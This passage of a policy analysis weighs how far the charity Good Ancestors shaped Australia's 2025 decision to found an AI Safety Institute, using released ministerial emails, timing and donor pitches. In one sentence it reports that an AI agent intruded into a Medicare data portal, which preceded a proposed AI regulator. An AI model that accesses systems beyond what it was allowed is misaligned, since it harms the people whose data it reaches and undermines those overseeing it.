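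| Partnerships with foreign institutes | Stayed in the International Network and signed agreements with the UK and Canada | Granted |
| Independence, including from the National AI Centre | Set up a separate branch in the same department, with no statute | Partly granted |
| $8 million to $50 million a year | Provided about $7.5 million a year on average | Narrowly missed |
| A focus on frontier risks | Covered both frontier risks and everyday harms | Partly granted |
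| An Australian AI Act | Declined in December 2025, then proposed a regulator for frontier developers in November 2026 | Refused, later partly revived |

The first four rows would look much the same if nobody had campaigned, because any government that copied the British institute would have ended up with a body that tests models, does research and works with its counterparts abroad. The other requests would have required ministers to spend more money, give up some control or commit to legislating, and the advocates did less well on those.

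The budget was close to the bottom of the range that Good Ancestors had given the Treasury. Officials may have taken their figure from the charity or worked it out themselves from the cost of a small branch.

A better test is whether the Institute took up ideas that were specific to the campaign. Around the end of 2024, Good Ancestors and the Gradient Institute drafted a proposal for an Australian institute, in which they argued that institutes elsewhere were neglecting AI agents. Gradient researchers later wrote the Australian institute's first publication, which was about agents. But the Department had published related research on agents before it announced the Institute, and the Gradient Institute lists a report on methods for assessing such systems among its own achievements. Gradient probably had more influence here as a research contractor than as a co-author of the proposal.

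Other people connected to the campaign, such as Paul Salmon and Alexander Saeri, have worked with the Institute. But Australia has few AI safety specialists, so an institute founded for different reasons might well have approached the same people.

### When the government moved

Advocates asked for an institute steadily from mid-2024, and some had asked for a similar body earlier, so their push does not explain why the government acted in the second half of 2025 and not sooner. The Seoul summit does not explain the timing either. By November 2025, 18 months had passed since the summit, and neither the December budget update nor the March budget had included money for an institute.

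Ed Husic lost the industry ministry in May 2025. InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector* reports that he told a conference in June that he wanted an AI Act but did not know whether it would come in that term of government. The Act was the larger of the campaign's two requests, and it had lost its main supporter in the ministry.

In early August ministers dropped the planned AI advisory panel. Evans (2026), in *AI Body Scrapped After 15 Months of Preparation and $188K Spent*, quotes an email of 7 August in which an adviser to Tim Ayres asked when officials would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". Two weeks later Startup Daily (2025) reported that the government was moving to abandon the AI Act and that Labor's members of parliament had split over it. Ministers had promised a national AI plan by the end of the year, and MYEFO, in December, was the next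 chance to fund its measures.

This sequence fits the change of minister and the government's calendar better than it fits the campaign. Labor had not given a clear answer to the March open letter. But advocates began meeting the new ministers' staff during these same months, so the timing does not rule out their influence.

Incident reporting is a useful comparison with the Institute. On 17 November 2025 Good Ancestors asked Andrew Charlton's office to include it in the National AI Plan, but the plan imposed no reporting duty on companies. A year later the government proposed compulsory reporting and a regulator. As iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* notes, this followed an AI agent's intrusion into a Medicare data portal. Ministers announced the proposal seven weeks after telling the public about the breach. No similar shock preceded the Institute, so persuasion by advocates or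 others is more likely to have mattered in that case.

### Emails with Charlton's office

The best evidence of contact is a set of emails between Good Ancestors and Charlton's office, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law. The earliest was sent on 23 July 2025, after a meeting that morning.

Charlton seems either to have asked what Australia could do about AI safety without regulation or to have doubted that it could do much. The charity Good Ancestors wrote that afternoon to answer "the Minister's provocation". It argued that, regulation aside, Australia could "invent the airbags and crumple zones of AI", and that an institute would help that industry grow. It added that the country would never solve its trust problem by calling itself powerless. It also sketched an AI Act that would require companies to meet technical standards,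 which a minister could update without going back to Parliament.

Four months before the announcement, the assistant minister's office had been told that an institute was worth having even without new regulation, and the government eventually adopted the idea in that form. This exchange is the best evidence in the released emails that advocates influenced the decision, but nothing rules out that ministers were already considering an institute.

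In August Good Ancestors sent the office its expert survey on AI threats, and the office passed it to Simon Writer, whose division now houses the Institute. The charity had to follow up to get a meeting, but by 3 October it was thanking the office for a "helpful conversation" with the Department. Ayres said in November that preparations had taken a few months, so Writer's staff were probably planning the Institute around this time. The released emails don't show whether the conversation covered the Institute.

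Good Ancestors also arranged an early November breakfast at Parliament House with CivAI, an American group that demonstrates how people could misuse AI. Charlton attended. According to the charity's follow-up email, he said he was keen to further involve Good Ancestors and Global Shield, another group concerned with catastrophic risks, in developing the National AI Plan.

By then the Plan was well advanced. Emails published in a separate release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that a minister's office was editing a draft on 6 November. Good Ancestors met one of Charlton's advisers on 20 November and sent its proposal for an institute at 5:01 that afternoon. Officials were supplying draft material for the announcement the same day. The proposal therefore came too late to prompt the decision, at least through Charlton's office. Good Ancestors does not seem to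 have known how close the announcement was, because three days earlier it was still hoping the Plan would include an institute.

The charity may also have had a small success that week on biosecurity. It had asked for compulsory safety screening of synthetic DNA imports, and the adviser wrote that evening of having "followed up with the Department". The Plan, published 12 days later, mentioned a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI, though the group had existed before the meeting. Good Ancestors wrote in February that it had been excited to see this in the Plan. The government did not make screening compulsory, and in May 2026 Good Ancestors coordinated a letter from more than 125 people asking for it again.

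On the morning of 24 November, Charlton's office asked for a call. Shortly afterwards Good Ancestors sent a quotation, "as discussed", praising the idea of a world-leading institute. The adviser replied, "Fantastic, thanks heaps!" The official media release quoted only the two ministers, but Sadler's statement the next day included the same sentence about prosperity and security. Ministers' staff evidently saw the charity as useful in supporting the announcement, which is a much smaller role than helping to decide on it.

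These emails come from a request that covered only communications between Charlton's office and Good Ancestors since 1 January 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Ayres was the senior minister, and the charity may also have dealt with Ayres's staff or with officials.

### Who else had access

Like Good Ancestors, OpenAI was in touch with ministers' staff. In August 2025 Kate Pounder of OpenAI sent Ayres's office a confidential briefing before an announcement and offered to include the minister in the company's media release, according to correspondence that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released. Charlton's office approached Good Ancestors in roughly the same way in November. Such emails show that an organisation was worth a minister's time, but they give little evidence of whose advice the minister took.

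The unions' influence on the National AI Plan is easier to see than the advocates'. On 6 November a minister's office asked officials to expand the section on workers. In a version ten days later, workers and unions "must have a strong voice" in how workplaces adopt AI, and by late November the promise of consultation had become one of "meaningful consultation". Nobody has published a comparable record of changes to the passages on the Institute. But the request for these drafts covered only the paragraph on unions, so this comparison may understate the advocates' influence.

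Paperwork from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources contains no sign that outsiders helped design the Institute. The released version of its November briefing lists three internal units under "consultation", though that heading may only record who had checked the briefing. The attached work plan is better evidence, because it schedules senior officials' approaches to outside groups for December, after the announcement. Charlton later said that the information sessions for unions, industry and community groups took place in April 2026.

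Dropping the advisory panel may have made private contacts more important. Startup Daily reported that when Senator Jane Hume asked about the decision, the Department said it would rely partly on "targeted consultations". Officials choose whom to approach in such consultations, which favours organisations that already have contacts in government. Good Ancestors had such contacts. It was still emailing Charlton's office in 2026, when they discussed data centres and copyright, and the office introduced it to the Attorney-General's staff.

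### Other explanations for the decision

The promise made in Seoul in May 2024 gave ministers a good reason to cite for an institute, but for 18 months it did not make them act. If it had driven the decision, the Department should have started on an institute soon afterwards, while Husic was minister. Instead, the Department joined the International Network without one and coordinated the work itself.

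The example of Australia's allies better explains the Institute's form. If ministers were copying other countries, they would probably choose familiar functions and announce the Institute with foreign governments in mind. The functions do follow the British model, and officials told Ayres that an International Network meeting in San Diego on 4 and 5 December would help publicise the new body. But a government could go a long time without following its allies' example. Allies had been setting it since 2023, and two other Seoul signatories, Germany and Italy, apparently still had no national institute in April 2025.

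The Institute announced in 2025 has no legal powers and came without an AI Act, as one would expect if business support had shaped it. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* that Microsoft was among those who welcomed the Institute, and the Business Council had asked for one. But companies would also have been comfortable with no institute. Their support mattered mainly because it meant that no powerful group opposed the Institute.

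The Department may also have wanted an institute for its own reasons. If so, officials would probably have built on their existing work and involved outsiders late, which is consistent with the record. By 24 November officials described their planning, including the structure, recruitment and computer systems, as "well-progressed". They also told Ayres that the Institute's international work and the beginnings of its risk monitoring were already in place. But public servants rarely plan a new branch for months without a minister's encouragement, and the released papers do not show who first suggested an institute.

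The explanation that best fits the timing is that an institute was politically easier for ministers than an Act. If so, the Institute would appear as the Act was dropped, and ministers would use the Institute to defend dropping it. The two announcements came a week apart, and in the November briefing officials described the Institute, which would not regulate anyone, as "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI".

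Husic told the television programme Four Corners that the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump" when it retreated from an Act (ABC News, 2026). He thought it had wanted to avoid another fight with Washington after its social media laws. Ayres denied that Trump had anything to do with it and cited the social media ban as proof that the government would regulate large technology companies. He added, "We've delivered an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute." Husic had left the ministry by the time the government dropped his proposal, and he had reason to resent its loss, so his account of his colleagues' motives needs some caution. Ayres's answer is more revealing, because he offered the Institute in response to a complaint that the government had retreated from regulation.

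Advocates still had a role under this explanation. A less demanding alternative is useful to ministers only if someone has already worked out what it is and shown that it has support. The campaign had spent more than a year doing both, and in April 2025 Sadler argued publicly that an institute would be easier to achieve than an Act. By presenting the institute and the Act together, advocates may have helped ministers grant the smaller request and refuse the larger one.

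### What advocates and their donors claim

Good Ancestors made wider claims about its influence in a funding pitch on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. It described an "outside game" of public campaigning and an "inside game" of talking directly to advisers and decision-makers. It reported a roughly tenfold increase in meetings with elected officials over the previous year. It also said it had noticed "echoes", meaning that officials mentioned hearing similar ideas from other people, whom the charity had sometimes reached through its public work.

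The charity wrote that the government had used its briefs in internal decisions, but that it could not share all its evidence publicly. Advisers to ministers have to keep some confidences, but a claim that donors cannot check is weaker evidence, particularly in a request for funds. The echoes of the campaign's ideas are also ambiguous, because officials could have heard the same ideas from people unconnected with the campaign. The pitch's list of successes omits the Institute, probably because Good Ancestors wrote the list before the announcement.

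The pitch helps to explain how a small charity got so many meetings. Sadler had spent 15 years in the public service, including a period as a senior political adviser, and knew how ministers' offices worked. The pitch also mentions that the British institute had funded some of the charity's research on new AI risks, so the advocates and the allies were not entirely separate influences on Canberra.

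Pip Foweraker, explaining a decision to support Good Ancestors privately, wrote that the charity's impact for each extra dollar would remain high because of its network and its "leverage into existing processes" in the federal government. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the charity a grant in 2025. Neither donor published an assessment of what Good Ancestors had changed, and the grant is evidence only of what the funder hoped it would achieve.

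Officials have recognised the advocates as experts. On its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Good Ancestors Policy, Harmony Intelligence and the Gradient Institute among the Australian contributors. Officials may plausibly have listened to them about the Institute, but the listing is not evidence that they did.

### Would the Institute have come anyway?

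One view is that advocates mattered mainly because they kept reminding the government of a promise it had not kept. The best evidence is that Charlton repeated the campaign's account of Seoul at the press conference. By then his office had been in regular contact with Good Ancestors for four months.

"Promise" overstates what Australia signed, which makes the campaign's part in this larger. Few people outside government would have read the declaration, and the claim that Australia had fallen behind on a commitment became common mostly because advocates repeated it. But the spread of that claim is better evidence of how ministers justified the decision than of why they made it. Good Ancestors mostly argued from public trust, new markets and the dangers of AI in its emails to Charlton's office, rather than from the commitment.

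The view that the Institute would have been created without the advocates rests on the Department's preparations, the lack of serious opposition and the government's need for something on safety in its Plan. Australia was already a member of the International Network, and officials were doing part of an institute's work. By August 2025 ministers had dropped the panel and were backing away from an Act, so they needed another source of technical advice.

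The government could have met that need by giving existing agencies some extra staff or putting a few engineers in the National AI Centre. Either would have fitted Charlton's view at the time. He argued against creating "a single agency responsible for AI", in words that Evans quotes, and wanted existing agencies to take responsibility. The government chose a separate testing body instead, partly because of foreign examples and partly because Australians had been asking for one since 2024 and kept asking the new ministers' staff while the plans were being developed.

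The evidence suggests that some kind of institute was likely by 2026 or 2027 even without the campaign, because the government had much to gain from one and little to lose. Advocates probably made it happen sooner and gave ministers a ready explanation of why it was needed. Sadler's claim that it would not have happened without them goes further than the evidence supports. The evidence also doesn't support a claim that they made no difference, since Charlton's office sought their views in July and was still asking for their help the day before the announcement.
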